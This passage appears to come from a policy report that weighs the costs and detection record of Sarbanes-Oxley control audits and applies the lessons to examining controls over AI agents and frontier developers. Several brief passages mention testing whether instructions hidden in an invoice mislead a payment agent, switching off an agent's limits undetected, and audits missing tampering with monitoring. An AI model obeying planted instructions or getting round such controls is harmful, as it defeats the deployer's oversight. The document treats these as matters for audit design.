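Audit firms rarely bill the attestation separately, so researchers have to infer its price. GAO looked at 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year of the change. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies paid for a trial run, and they rose by another $47,000 the year after.

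Companies that lose an exemption have usually grown, and growth raises audit fees anyway. To separate the two effects, GAO fitted an equation to five years of data on 96 of the companies:

log(audit fees) = company baseline + β × log(revenue) + Ω × A + year effect + error

A is 1 in years when the company needs an attestation and 0 otherwise, so Ω measures how much fees differ between those years when revenue is the same. GAO found fees 19 percent higher with the attestation. Growth may still explain some of that difference, since a company that buys a foreign subsidiary becomes harder to audit even if its revenue barely changes. GAO warns that neither result generalizes to all public companies.

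The audit fee is only part of the cost. A 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, which GAO cites, found that internal compliance costs averaged about $700,000 for companies with one location and $1.6 million for those with ten or more. These results do not generalize beyond the companies surveyed.

Sources disagree about whether costs are still rising. One audit committee member told GAO that from 2012 to 2024, the hours the auditor spent testing controls at the member's company rose from 3,000 to 8,000, and the company's audit fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The company hadn't grown in proportion, and the member blamed evolving PCAOB requirements. PCAOB officials replied that the standard has not changed since 2007 and that their approach to inspections has been consistent. In GAO's sample, fees did not change significantly from 2019 to 2023.

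Both accounts could be partly true. If inspectors criticise a firm for thin evidence on one audit, the firm may tell all its teams to document more, and audit hours will rise even though the standard hasn't changed. We can't tell from one company's experience how common this is. But a regulator for AI agents should expect examiners to respond to inspections as well as to the written rules, and should track hours per examination from the first year.

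Invoices don't capture every burden of compliance. In *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, testimony to a House subcommittee in favour of a narrower duty, Cunningham (2025) relays practitioners' reports that exhaustive control testing left audit teams less time for difficult accounting judgements, and that inspectors' questions about last year's controls arrived while teams were busy with this year's accounts. The testimony doesn't measure how often this happened, but the mechanism is plausible because experienced auditors are scarce and checking routine approvals leaves them less time for doubtful valuations.

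### A total for 1,600 companies

The SEC's May 2026 proposal would exempt 1,596 companies from attestation, according to the Federal Register, which allows a rough check on the figures above. Multiplying GAO's median by 1,600 companies gives about $350 million a year. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that accounting firms stand to lose more than $400 million. The table compares these figures with other estimates that the SEC cites.

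| Basis | Per company | Total for 1,600 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Academic study from 2017 | $100,000 | $160 million |
| SEC's current estimate of outside costs | $202,500 | $324 million |
| SEC's 2019 estimate | $210,000 | $336 million |
| GAO's median | $219,000 | $350 million |
| *Financial Times*, as relayed by Umesh | $250,000 or more (implied) | More than $400 million |

The SEC's current estimate also includes 375 hours of staff time per company, or 600,000 hours in all.

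The agreement among the last four rows is reassuring but partly coincidental. A total based on the median will be too low if a few companies pay far more than the rest. In the SEC's 2009 survey, the mean audit fee for controls was 2.1 times the median. If GAO's figures were skewed as much, the total would be about $730 million. The companies in the proposal are also larger than those GAO studied, which suggests a higher total. Georgiev points out that they include GE Vernova, an energy equipment maker with a public float of $144 billion. Some companies would keep buying the attestation, which would lower the total, but fewer than 6 percent of exempt companies did so in 2024. A range of $300 million to $700 million is therefore better than a single figure, though it leaves out most of the companies' internal costs.

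### What exemption saves and loses

Attestation fees are a net cost only if the attestation does nothing useful. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) tried to estimate the costs and benefits of attestation in dollars, using data on American companies from 2003 to 2014. According to a summary of their paper by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, 5,302 companies exempt from attestation saved $388 million in audit fees. But about 9.3 percent of the exempt companies that declared their controls effective probably had ineffective ones. Attestation would have cut this share to an estimated 5.8 percent.

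They then estimated that unfixed weaknesses at the suspected misreporters reduced operating performance by $719 million. They also estimated that share prices were slow to reflect a $935 million decline, because investors did not know about the weaknesses.

Adding the two losses together would be a mistake. The $719 million is profit the companies never made, but much of the $935 million is a transfer, since an investor who overpaid lost roughly what the seller gained. The fair comparison is therefore between $388 million and $719 million, which still favours attestation.

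Even that comparison depends on how much of the loss an auditor would have prevented. A fall from 9.3 to 5.8 percent removes a little over a third of the misreporting. If the $719 million covers every suspected misreporter and losses would have fallen in proportion, attestation would have saved about $270 million, less than it cost. The calculation also depends on how the researchers identified companies with secretly weak controls, which nobody could observe directly. The study makes a good case that exemption causes real losses, but it doesn't settle whether they exceed the fees.

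Every exempt company saves a fee, while the losses come from about one in eleven of them. A regulator that could identify likely misreporters in advance would do better to examine only those companies than to examine all or none.

### Which costs would differ for AI agents

Nobody has measured the cost of attesting to controls over AI agents, so the following is reasoning from financial audits.

GAO's $219,000 would probably be too low a starting point because it is the price of adding an opinion on controls to an existing audit, done by a firm that already knows the company's business. An examiner of AI agents would have no existing audit to build on. Companies would also have to find and list their agents and document the controls, much as they documented their accounting procedures in 2004.

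Automatic logs should make testing cheaper. An auditor who checks second approvals by hand might look at forty payments out of several thousand. If an agent prepares the payments and the software logs each step, a short program can check every payment above $50,000 for a valid approval. An examiner would first have to establish that the log is complete and that the agent cannot alter it. Finance executives told GAO that new compliance software similarly adds to audit work in its first year and may save money later.

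Expert time would probably cost more. An examiner has to know how to weigh audit evidence and how to plant hidden instructions in an invoice to see whether the agent obeys them. Few people can do both, and if thousands of deployers faced the same deadline, they would bid against one another for those people. A staggered start would therefore lower costs as well as help researchers measure the effects.

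Frequent model changes could affect compliance costs the most. A company may keep the same payment approval rule for ten years but replace the model behind its payment agent several times in a single year. A spending cap that the payment software enforces does not depend on the model, so an examiner could skip retesting it after a model change. The examiner would, however, need to repeat any test of whether hidden instructions mislead the agent.

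Sharing a vendor could lower the cost for each deployer. If hundreds of deployers build on one developer's model, one examiner could test the developer's controls once for all of them. Auditors already do something similar with payroll processors, producing one report on a processor's controls that serves many clients. If such an examination cost $2 million and 500 deployers split the cost equally, each would pay $4,000. Each deployer would still need someone to test its own permissions, limits and approval steps.

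An invented example gives a sense of the relative costs. Suppose a deployer has thirty controls, each test takes twenty hours, and an examiner charges $400 an hour. Ten of the controls depend on how the model behaves, and the deployer uses four models in succession during the year. Each row below adds one change to the row above it.

| Assumption | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All thirty controls tested once | 600 | $240,000 |
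| Ten controls retested for each of the four models | 1,200 | $480,000 |
| Logs halve the work on the other twenty | 1,000 | $400,000 |
| A shared examination of the developer replaces half of the model tests | 600 | $240,000, plus a share of that examination |

The hours are guesses, but they show why the mistake in AS 2 would waste more time here. An unnecessary test of a stable accounting control wastes twenty hours a year, while one that depends on the model wastes eighty because the examiner repeats it for every new version. Dropping five such tests in the second row would save 400 hours, twice as much as the automatic logs save in the third. The first standard for agents would therefore need to specify which controls examiners may leave out, and inspectors would have to accept those omissions.

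A paid trial would give a regulator a better cost forecast than the SEC had in 2003. The regulator could recruit a few dozen deployers of different sizes and have examiners record their hours for each control, through at least one change of model. It could publish the mean and median for each company size, separating the first year from later years. The trial would have to include the examiners' fees even if another body was going to write the examiners' standard. The SEC left auditors' fees out of its 2003 estimate because another body was going to write the auditing standard.

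## Finding out what clean opinions missed

Researchers who study companies whose accounts later proved wrong find that auditors had usually given those companies' controls a clean opinion beforehand. In most of their samples, between a fifth and a third of the companies had reported a weakness or received an adverse opinion before the trouble became public. These rates don't show whether the audits were worth their cost, because nobody can count the errors that better controls prevented. They are more useful for working out how a similar regime for AI agents might fail, especially alongside the cases of Wells Fargo, Silicon Valley Bank and Macy's, whose auditor had approved their controls.

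### How often a warning came in time

*The effectiveness of the auditor's opinion on the internal controls* (Radu and Segalin Zanella, 2022) compared 53 American companies that restated their accounts with 53 that did not. It counted a warning as timely if the auditor gave an adverse opinion on controls during the misstatement or in the year before it. The remaining restating companies had favourable opinions. According to GAO, auditors revised those opinions only after the problem was public.

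Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that restated their accounts and were known to have had weak controls at the time of the error. They later studied a larger sample with Biyu Wu, in work described by Global Compliance News. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2015), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, studied frauds instead of restatements. Cunningham reports a stricter count by the Center for Audit Quality, which checked whether the report on controls had named the issue that later led to the restatement.

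| Study | Sample | Warned beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Radu and Segalin Zanella | 53 restating companies, 2005–2018 | 34% |
| Rice and Weber | Restating companies with known weaknesses | 32.4% |
| Rice, Weber and Wu | 659 restating companies, 2004–2010 | 20% (134 companies) |
| Donelson and colleagues, with a count that GAO gives | 127 frauds revealed in 2005–2010 | 28% (36 frauds) |
| Center for Audit Quality, in Cunningham | Control reports before material restatements, 2013–2022 | 8–26%, depending on the year |

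The 34 percent figure is imprecise because it represents only about 18 of 53 companies. Even if the 53 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 23 to 47 percent. But the other studies used different samples and also found that most companies gave no warning.

All of these studies benefit from hindsight, since a company that has restated can hardly claim that its controls worked. An auditor a year earlier might have seen only forty valid approvals, so some of the misses were probably reasonable.

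Bad luck is unlikely to explain all the unreported weaknesses, because reporting varied with the incentives of the people involved. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed outside capital or paid their auditor more for other services. They were more likely to report one after a recent change of auditor or management, or when the auditor had put in more effort. Clients of the largest audit firms reported fewer existing weaknesses, but this may be because those firms stop more errors from reaching the accounts, so that the remaining restatements involve the weaknesses that are hardest to find.

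### Errors that never happened

A regime can succeed and still have a low detection rate. Suppose that 100 companies would publish false accounts if none of them improved their controls. Under one regime, the prospect of an audit leads 60 of them to fix their controls before year end. Auditors warn about 14 of the 40 that still publish false accounts, a detection rate of 35 percent. Under a stricter regime, 80 companies fix their controls, and auditors warn about 5 of the remaining 20. The detection rate is lower, at 25 percent, but half as many companies publish false accounts.

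This could have happened under Section 404. Donelson and colleagues point out that a company need not disclose a weakness it fixes before year-end. Rice and Weber found that the share of companies reporting existing weaknesses declined over time, which gave them reason to doubt that controls were improving. The decline may also mean that companies had fixed the easy problems. Undiscovered frauds are missing as well, and counting them would probably lower the detection rate, because a company that can hide a fraud may also be able to hide a weakness.

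Comparing what happens after adverse and clean opinions is a better test of whether adverse opinions are informative. Donelson and colleagues studied 14,093 opinions from late 2004 to 2007, of which 1,488 were adverse. They matched companies that had reported a material weakness with similar companies that had reported none. Fraud was revealed within three years at 2.49 percent of the companies with a weakness and 0.92 percent of those without one. An adverse opinion was therefore associated with a higher risk of fraud, although about 97 percent of the companies that received one had no fraud revealed in that time.

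Admitting a weakness might itself attract lawyers and regulators, who would then find more frauds. To guard against this, the researchers left out cases in which the legal complaint mentioned the weakness, and the result held. The companies with weaknesses also had more of the unusual accruals and sales growth that often accompany manipulation.

### Executives who can bypass the controls

More than 90 percent of the 127 fraud cases named the chief executive or finance chief. These executives can bypass controls that bind everyone else, which is called management override. For example, a finance chief can inflate sales by telling a clerk to record a false order and then approving it. An auditor who samples approvals will find that a second person approved the order.

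Accountants have long disagreed about whether good controls reduce fraud by senior management. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants warned in 2005 that otherwise effective controls could not be relied on to stop it. Donelson and colleagues tested this by examining which weaknesses preceded the discovery of frauds already under way. If executives had exploited a gap in one process, the fraud should have appeared in the same area as the weakness, but it did so in only 5 of 27 cases. Company-wide weaknesses, such as poorly trained accounting staff or loose control over manual ledger entries, predicted fraud, but weaknesses confined to one account or process did not.

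Weak controls probably predicted fraud because company-wide weaknesses leave executives free to commit it wherever they choose. If weak controls were only a sign of a dishonest company, they should also have predicted frauds that began later, and they did not. Twenty-seven cases are too few to show which company-wide controls matter most.

Override may be easier with AI agents, because one settings change can remove a control from every transaction. Suppose an operations chief is behind on payments at the end of a quarter. An engineer agrees to lift the payment agent's spending limit and switch off human approval on Friday night, then restores both on Monday. An examiner who tests the limit on Tuesday will find it working. To catch the change, the examiner needs to know who can alter the controls and needs a record, which those people can't edit, of every alteration. Somebody who doesn't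 report to the operations chief should also get an alert when a limit changes.

### Unauthorised accounts at Wells Fargo

Serious misconduct can also coexist with a clean opinion without override. From 2011, employees at the bank Wells Fargo under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not requested. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, found that they might have opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for 565,000 credit cards without permission. According to the bank's analysis, customers had paid about $2.4 million in fees on these accounts and cards.

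Wells Fargo made a profit of about $23 billion in 2015, and the fees came to roughly 0.01% of that. KPMG, the bank's auditor, gave clean opinions on its financial controls while the practice went on. KPMG later told US senators that it had known of some of the misconduct, but that not every illegal act meaningfully affects a company's accounts or the controls over them.

That defence is sound for the accounts, but fees are a poor measure of the harm because employees had also misused customers' identities. Investors were eventually harmed too, by penalties that included a $3 billion settlement with federal authorities in 2020. An amount that is immaterial when the company books it can still be a sign of conduct that will cost far more.

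An agent could do something similar without any sales target for staff. A customer service agent might misread vague replies as consent and sign up 20,000 people for a $5 monthly plan. The deployer's revenue would rise by $100,000 a month, which a large company would hardly notice. An examiner who judged importance by the deployer's accounts would treat the faulty consent check as trivial. The examiner would instead have to add up the harm to all 20,000 customers.

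### Silicon Valley Bank's last annual report

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, filed its annual report on February 24, 2023. The report, SVB Financial Group's *Form 10-K* (2023), came with an auditor's attestation under Section 404(b). The auditor, again KPMG, concluded that the bank had maintained effective control over financial reporting. On March 8 the bank tried to raise emergency capital. Within two days customers had tried to withdraw more than $140 billion, about four-fifths of its end-of-December deposits, and the bank had collapsed.

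The bank had bought long-term bonds, which lose market value when interest rates rise. It held $120.1 billion of securities against $16.0 billion of shareholders' equity, so a 13 percent fall in the securities' value would have equalled its equity. Accounting rules allow a bank to carry bonds at cost if it intends to hold them until they mature, and to give their market value in the notes. The bank's controls could therefore produce accurate financial statements even though its position was very dangerous.

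The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* records that in January 2023 the Fed staff who supervised the bank kept its rating for governance and controls at "Deficient-1". That rating concerned how the bank was run, whereas KPMG's opinion concerned whether it could produce reliable accounts, so both could have been right.

KPMG knew about several of the bank's problems. *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that the Federal Reserve told KPMG in April 2022 of "foundational weaknesses" in the bank's internal audit department. KPMG decided that this had no implications for its audit, and later said it had not relied on the department's information for more than three years. The day before it finished the audit, KPMG completed a checklist of threats to the bank's survival and identified none, though the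 minority staff counted at least six that it knew about.

The point about internal audit matters more for an opinion on controls. An auditor can do more testing itself instead of relying on a weak internal audit department, but the company still lacks a department that can check its other controls. Donelson and colleagues count a poor internal audit function as a company-wide weakness. Even so, the Senate staff took no position on whether KPMG had broken auditing standards, and no regulator's review had suggested that its audits contributed to the failures. KPMG replied that regulators had also thought the bank unlikely to fail.

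Agent controls can work perfectly while enforcing a reckless decision. If a company lets an agent delete customer records without approval, an examiner may correctly confirm that the agent deletes only the records it has permission to delete, yet customers could still lose their data. An opinion on agents would need to cover how the company decided which powers to grant, or state plainly that it does not cover that decision.

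### What auditors say they promise

The expectation gap is auditors' term for the difference between what the public thinks an audit opinion means and what the auditor agreed to do. KPMG's lead partner on the Silicon Valley Bank audit told Senate staff that judging a client's "risky or even reckless business strategy" was not the firm's job. In Bloomberg Government's *KPMG’s Work for Silicon Valley Bank Exposes Audit Limits*, former PCAOB member Dan Goelzer similarly says that an opinion on the accounts doesn't mean a company is stable.

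The gap is therefore partly about what an opinion covers and partly about how much confidence it offers. Ibracon (2023), a Brazilian auditors' body, stresses that auditors offer "reasonable" assurance and work within a larger system of directors, managers and internal auditors. In its standard wording, which appears in Macy's annual report, KPMG warns that financial controls "may not prevent or detect misstatements".

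Auditors and their critics can both find support in the fraud data. Only 225 of the opinions that Donelson and colleagues examined were issued in the three years before a fraud was revealed. Even if all 225 had been clean, more than 98 percent of clean opinions would not have been followed by a revealed fraud within three years. That percentage is high mainly because fraud is rare, and an auditor who approved every company without looking would have scored about as well. Of the 127 frauds, 91 came to light without an earlier report of a material weakness.

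A clear label can reduce misunderstanding about what an opinion covers. The opinion could list the agents, powers and harms the examiner covered, with the exclusions on the first page. But a label doesn't help when the examiner misses a weakness in something the opinion did cover.

### Three years of hidden costs at Macy's

Delivery firms often bill retailers after the parcels have arrived, so a retailer's accountants estimate the cost and record it in advance as an accrual. Fortune (2024) reports that an employee at Macy's, the department store chain, made a mistake in late 2021 and covered it up with false accruals for about three years. By November 2024, about $151 million of delivery costs was missing from the accounts. Lake (2024) puts the company's total delivery costs over that time at about $4.36 billion, so the employee had hidden about 3.5 percent of them.

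If the employee hid the same amount each quarter, profits were too high by about $50 million a year. Macy's reported a pre-tax profit of $1.48 billion for fiscal 2022, so the error would have been about 3 percent of that. Its corrected figure for 2023 was $43 million, after large write-downs, so the same error would have been bigger than the profit. An auditor who sets aside an item because it is small this year can't assume it will stay unimportant.

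KPMG had judged the company's financial controls effective as of February 3, 2024, about two years into the cover-up. That December, Reuters' *Macy's says internal control not effective after employee made entries* reported that management had re-evaluated the controls and found them ineffective as of that date. Someone other than the employee could have compared the accruals with the bills that later arrived. Public documents don't show whether KPMG tested such a check or what evidence it saw, so it isn't clear whether the audit was poor or whether a good one could also have missed the fraud. KPMG audited all three companies, but that isn't strong evidence about the firm, because the companies were chosen to illustrate different causes of failure.

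Macy's corrected its figures for 2021 to 2023 without amending the original reports. A researcher who counts only companies that refile their accounts could miss Macy's and so slightly overstate the detection rate.

### Many small errors by one agent

At Macy's, one person had to keep making false entries, but an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times without anyone intending it. Suppose the manufacturer's agent pays 200,000 invoices a year and sends 0.5 percent of the payments to the wrong account because it misreads one supplier's layout. It would make 1,000 wrong payments a year, each well below the $50,000 threshold for human approval.

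An examiner who samples forty payments at random will probably miss the problem:

chance of seeing no error = (1 − 0.005)⁴⁰ ≈ 82 percent

The examiner would need to test about 600 payments to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. A program could check all 200,000, but only against something it can verify, such as a list of bank details that suppliers had confirmed separately. A valid approval in the log would not help. Since the errors come from one layout, the examiner could find them faster by testing a few invoices from every supplier than by drawing more at random.

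### Opinions that arrive after the event

KPMG's next opinion on Macy's, as of February 1, 2025, was also clean, although the false entries had continued until November 2024, three-quarters of the way through the fiscal year. The opinion may have been correct, because the company had time to repair its controls before year end. But repairing a control doesn't undo what an agent did before the repair, so an opinion on agents should cover the whole period and mention serious weaknesses that the company has since fixed.

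Adverse opinions issued after an incident can also make a regime look better than it is. After an agent causes a public incident, the examiner will likely conclude that the controls were weak. If a regulator then counts adverse opinions among companies that had incidents, the examiners will seem to have identified the dangerous companies in advance. Companies also have a reason to delay admitting weaknesses. The American Accounting Association describes research finding that companies that restated their accounts were more likely to be penalized if they had already admitted weaknesses.

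To measure detection accurately, a regulator would have to keep an unaltered copy of each opinion as signed. For every serious incident, it could then record when the relevant control first failed, the conclusion of the last opinion before the incident, and whether that opinion covered the control. Examiners could also report, in confidence, the weaknesses that companies fixed because of an examination. These reports would not show how many incidents the examinations prevented, but they would supply part of the evidence missing for Section 404.

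## Choosing between a company's own statement and an outside opinion

Outside examiners seem to find weaknesses that managers miss or play down, though nobody has measured the effect well. But auditors missed most of the weaknesses behind later restatements, so a legislator might ask whether to require an outside opinion at all. Canada and the United Kingdom rely on the company's own statement about its controls, and Japan requires a narrower outside opinion than the United States does. Most AI laws so far rely on the developer's own account. Illinois is the only US state that requires an outside audit, starting in 2028.

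### Four ways to vouch for financial controls

A statement by management alone costs the least. US companies that are exempt from Section 404(b) still have to make one under Section 404(a). Canada's National Instrument 52-109 similarly requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to each certify that they have evaluated the company's ICFR, and the company must publish their conclusion along with any material weakness. Canadian regulators had also proposed requiring an auditor's opinion, but dropped the proposal in March 2006 because of the delays and disputes over Section 404 in the United States.

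In the United Kingdom, the whole board makes the statement. Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, which applies to financial years beginning in or after January 2026, boards should declare whether their material controls were effective at the balance sheet date and describe any that were not. The declaration covers operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones, and each board decides which controls are material. No outsider has to check the declaration, and a company can depart from the provision if it explains why. The first declarations are due in 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how candid boards will be.

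The British rule has one clear advantage for overseeing AI agents, which is that it can cover controls that don't affect the accounts. If the manufacturer's agent could delete the company's customer database, Section 404 might not apply, because the accounts could still be accurate, but a British board would have to consider whether the control that prevents the deletion is material.

Japan also requires an auditor's opinion. Under its Financial Instruments and Exchange Act, in a regime often called J-SOX, management has assessed financial controls since 2008, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether management's report is fair. The auditor therefore gives a clean opinion if management correctly reports a material weakness. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 (FDICIA) had already made auditors attest to management's report at larger banks.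 Altamuro and Beatty studied the effects of those rules.

Under Section 404(b), the auditor gives its own opinion on the controls themselves and, since 2007, no separate one on management's assessment.

A company's own statement and an outside opinion differ most when managers are wrong. For example, management may not have noticed that any operator at the manufacturer can switch off human approval for the agent's payments.

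| Form | Example | Who has to test the approval step | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management statement | Section 404(a), Canada | Management | That controls are effective |
| Board declaration | UK Provision 29 | Management, with the board reviewing its work | The same, unless a director asks the right question |
| Opinion on management's report | Japan | Management, then the auditor | That the report is wrong, if the auditor catches the flaw |
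| Direct opinion on controls | Section 404(b) | Management and the auditor, each reaching its own conclusion | That controls are ineffective, if the auditor catches the flaw |

The last two rows look almost the same, but under the Japanese form much depends on which parts of the business management chooses to assess. Managers could limit much of their detailed testing to business units that made up about two-thirds of sales. Japan's accounting council revised the standards in 2023, partly because material weaknesses kept turning up outside the areas managers had assessed.

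A deployer could have the same problem with its list of agents. If an engineer has connected an unlisted agent to the payment system, management's report can be accurate about every agent it covers and still omit that one. An examiner giving a direct opinion would have to look for unlisted agents, for instance by comparing the list with the credentials the payment system accepts and the bills from model providers.

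### Whether outside examiners find more

Raw counts of ineffective controls are little help in judging what an auditor adds, because the companies exempt from auditor attestation are mostly small. Audit Analytics, a firm that tracks company filings, found that roughly 40 percent of exempt US companies have reported ineffective controls in recent years, against about 6 percent of companies with an attestation. The gap seems to favour management statements, but it may arise because small companies have weaker controls. A company with three people in its finance department, for example, may be unable to separate duties properly.

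A better approach is to ask who found each flaw. Bedard and Graham (2011) studied control deficiencies that American companies had not repaired by year end in the early years of Section 404. Auditors had detected about three-quarters of them, mostly by testing controls, and companies tended to rate the flaws as less serious than their auditors did. That figure probably overstates the auditors' share of all flaws, because the study left out those that companies found and fixed before year end. The disagreement over severity may matter more, because a company must publish a flaw it classifies as a material weakness but not one it classifies as a significant deficiency.

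Japan's first results also suggest that fewer material weaknesses come to light under a weaker form of opinion. About 2 percent of Japanese companies reported a material weakness in the first year, while 16.9 percent of American companies received adverse opinions in 2005. However, Japanese companies had seen the American experience and had time to prepare, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the form of the opinion.

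Of the American studies of exempt companies described earlier, Ge, Koester and McVay's supports attestation, while the one on companies released from it in 2020 found little difference without it. The second finding is the best argument for requiring only a management statement, but it applies poorly to AI agents because the released companies still had an auditor checking their accounts. A manager who called a broken control effective ran some risk that the auditor would find the resulting error. A deployer making a statement about its agents would face no such check, so a statement alone would be weaker for agents than Section 404(a) is for accounts.

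### AI laws that rely on the developer

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*, they must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model and describe any third-party evaluations. They don't have to commission an evaluation. SB 53 is a little weaker than Section 404(a), because developers must describe their controls but don't have to test them or conclude whether they work.

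An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor every year from January 2026, according to the California Legislature's summary. The governor vetoed it in 2024. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that New York's RAISE Act included annual independent audits when the governor signed it, with amendments still to come. The amended Act, which applies from January 2027, does not require these audits.

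Something similar happened with small American companies under Section 404(b). The SEC postponed their attestations several times, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. A legislator who starts with a company's own statement and promises an outside opinion later should expect pressure to drop the outside opinion. Putting its start date in the statute would help, though the New York case suggests that would not be enough.

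The European Union's AI Act also relies mainly on the developer. Since August 2025, companies offering general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, have had to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not make them hire an auditor. Developers may sign its code of practice as a way to show compliance, and those that do agree to have qualified outside evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. These evaluators would examine how a model behaves, but might not check whether the company's approval steps or spending limits had worked during the year.

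The Act's phrase "based on internal control" could mislead an accountant. It describes the assessment required for most high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, in which the provider checks its own compliance.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say it goes significantly further than the California and New York laws because it requires an annual third-party audit. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, this requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

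Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer can insist on review at its own premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on safety frameworks and describes any material deviations. That section requires developers to write a framework and follow it, so the audit largely tests whether a company followed its own framework. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) likewise describes the audits as confirming compliance with companies' own standards.

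Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a person will review the logs of its internal agents every month. It could pass the audit by holding twelve reviews a year, even if its agents can break into another company's systems in an afternoon. A developer that promised daily reviews and missed ten would have to explain a deviation. The audit could therefore encourage developers to promise less.

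The auditor must also give "a detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry them out. This clause could bring the Illinois audit close to Section 404(b) if auditors test whether the controls work, but it could add very little if they only describe who is responsible for what. The engrossed text doesn't require the auditor to conclude whether the controls are effective, and it doesn't specify a level of assurance.

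The EU's Digital Services Act, which the law firm Cooley (2026) mentions as a parallel, is more exact. Very large online platforms must pay for a yearly audit of their compliance, and rules under the Act require the auditor to reach reasonable assurance and give a positive or negative opinion. Illinois could have adopted both requirements.

Under the engrossed text, a developer may follow a designated federal law on safety incidents instead of the Illinois Act only if that law requires independent audits about as strict as the Act's. Congress could still override the state law directly.

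### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The AI commitment that most resembles Section 404(b) is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (AFP, 2026) reports that the accord is under 400 words long and includes a request that companies make sure their AI does not hack other systems "in unintended ways". It is therefore one of the few audit commitments that directly cover an agent's actions.

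*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls in place a month later, by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Until the standards exist, an auditor can examine how controls are designed but has no agreed criteria for judging whether they are effective. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

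Congress has three main proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as of December 4. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act both rely on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies outside the developer. MONITOR would also require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the company deploys them, even internally. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

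| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Outside check | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None required | – |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Applies from January 2027 | None required | – |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act in force; code voluntary | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions | Models with systemic risk |
| Illinois Act | Signed; audits from January 2028 | Annual independent audit | Large developers' compliance, mainly with their own frameworks |
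| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by December 31, 2026 | External auditor | Whether six companies' internal controls work |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations | Frontier developers |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations, plus a licence | Advanced models before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators | Models before internal or external deployment |

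Except for parts of the EU Act, these rules all target developers of the most capable models. None would require the manufacturer to have an outsider examine the controls on its payment agent. A duty on deployers would therefore be new, whichever form of assurance it required.

### How much confidence an AI audit can give

The Illinois Act and the accord both use the word "audit" without specifying how thorough an audit must be. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is the policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. At higher levels, the auditor has more access and takes less on trust.

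| Level | The auditor's work | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months testing one system from outside, with some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with partial access to the models' internals, company records and staff in several departments | Problems outside the sampled areas, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
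| AAL-3, high | Several years of continuous monitoring, full access to models and the right to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by separate teams, including on hardware, with unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

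*Frontier AI Auditing* presents its cost figures for auditing a frontier developer as very uncertain. Even its estimate for AAL-1 is higher than the $219,000 that GAO found for adding an attestation to an existing financial audit.

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company says about itself. The auditor might test a model for three weeks and report no sign that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This finding would be useful, but it would be weak evidence about a different model that the company uses only internally. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, compares records of decisions with the written policy, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using. The auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term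 goal for the leading developers.

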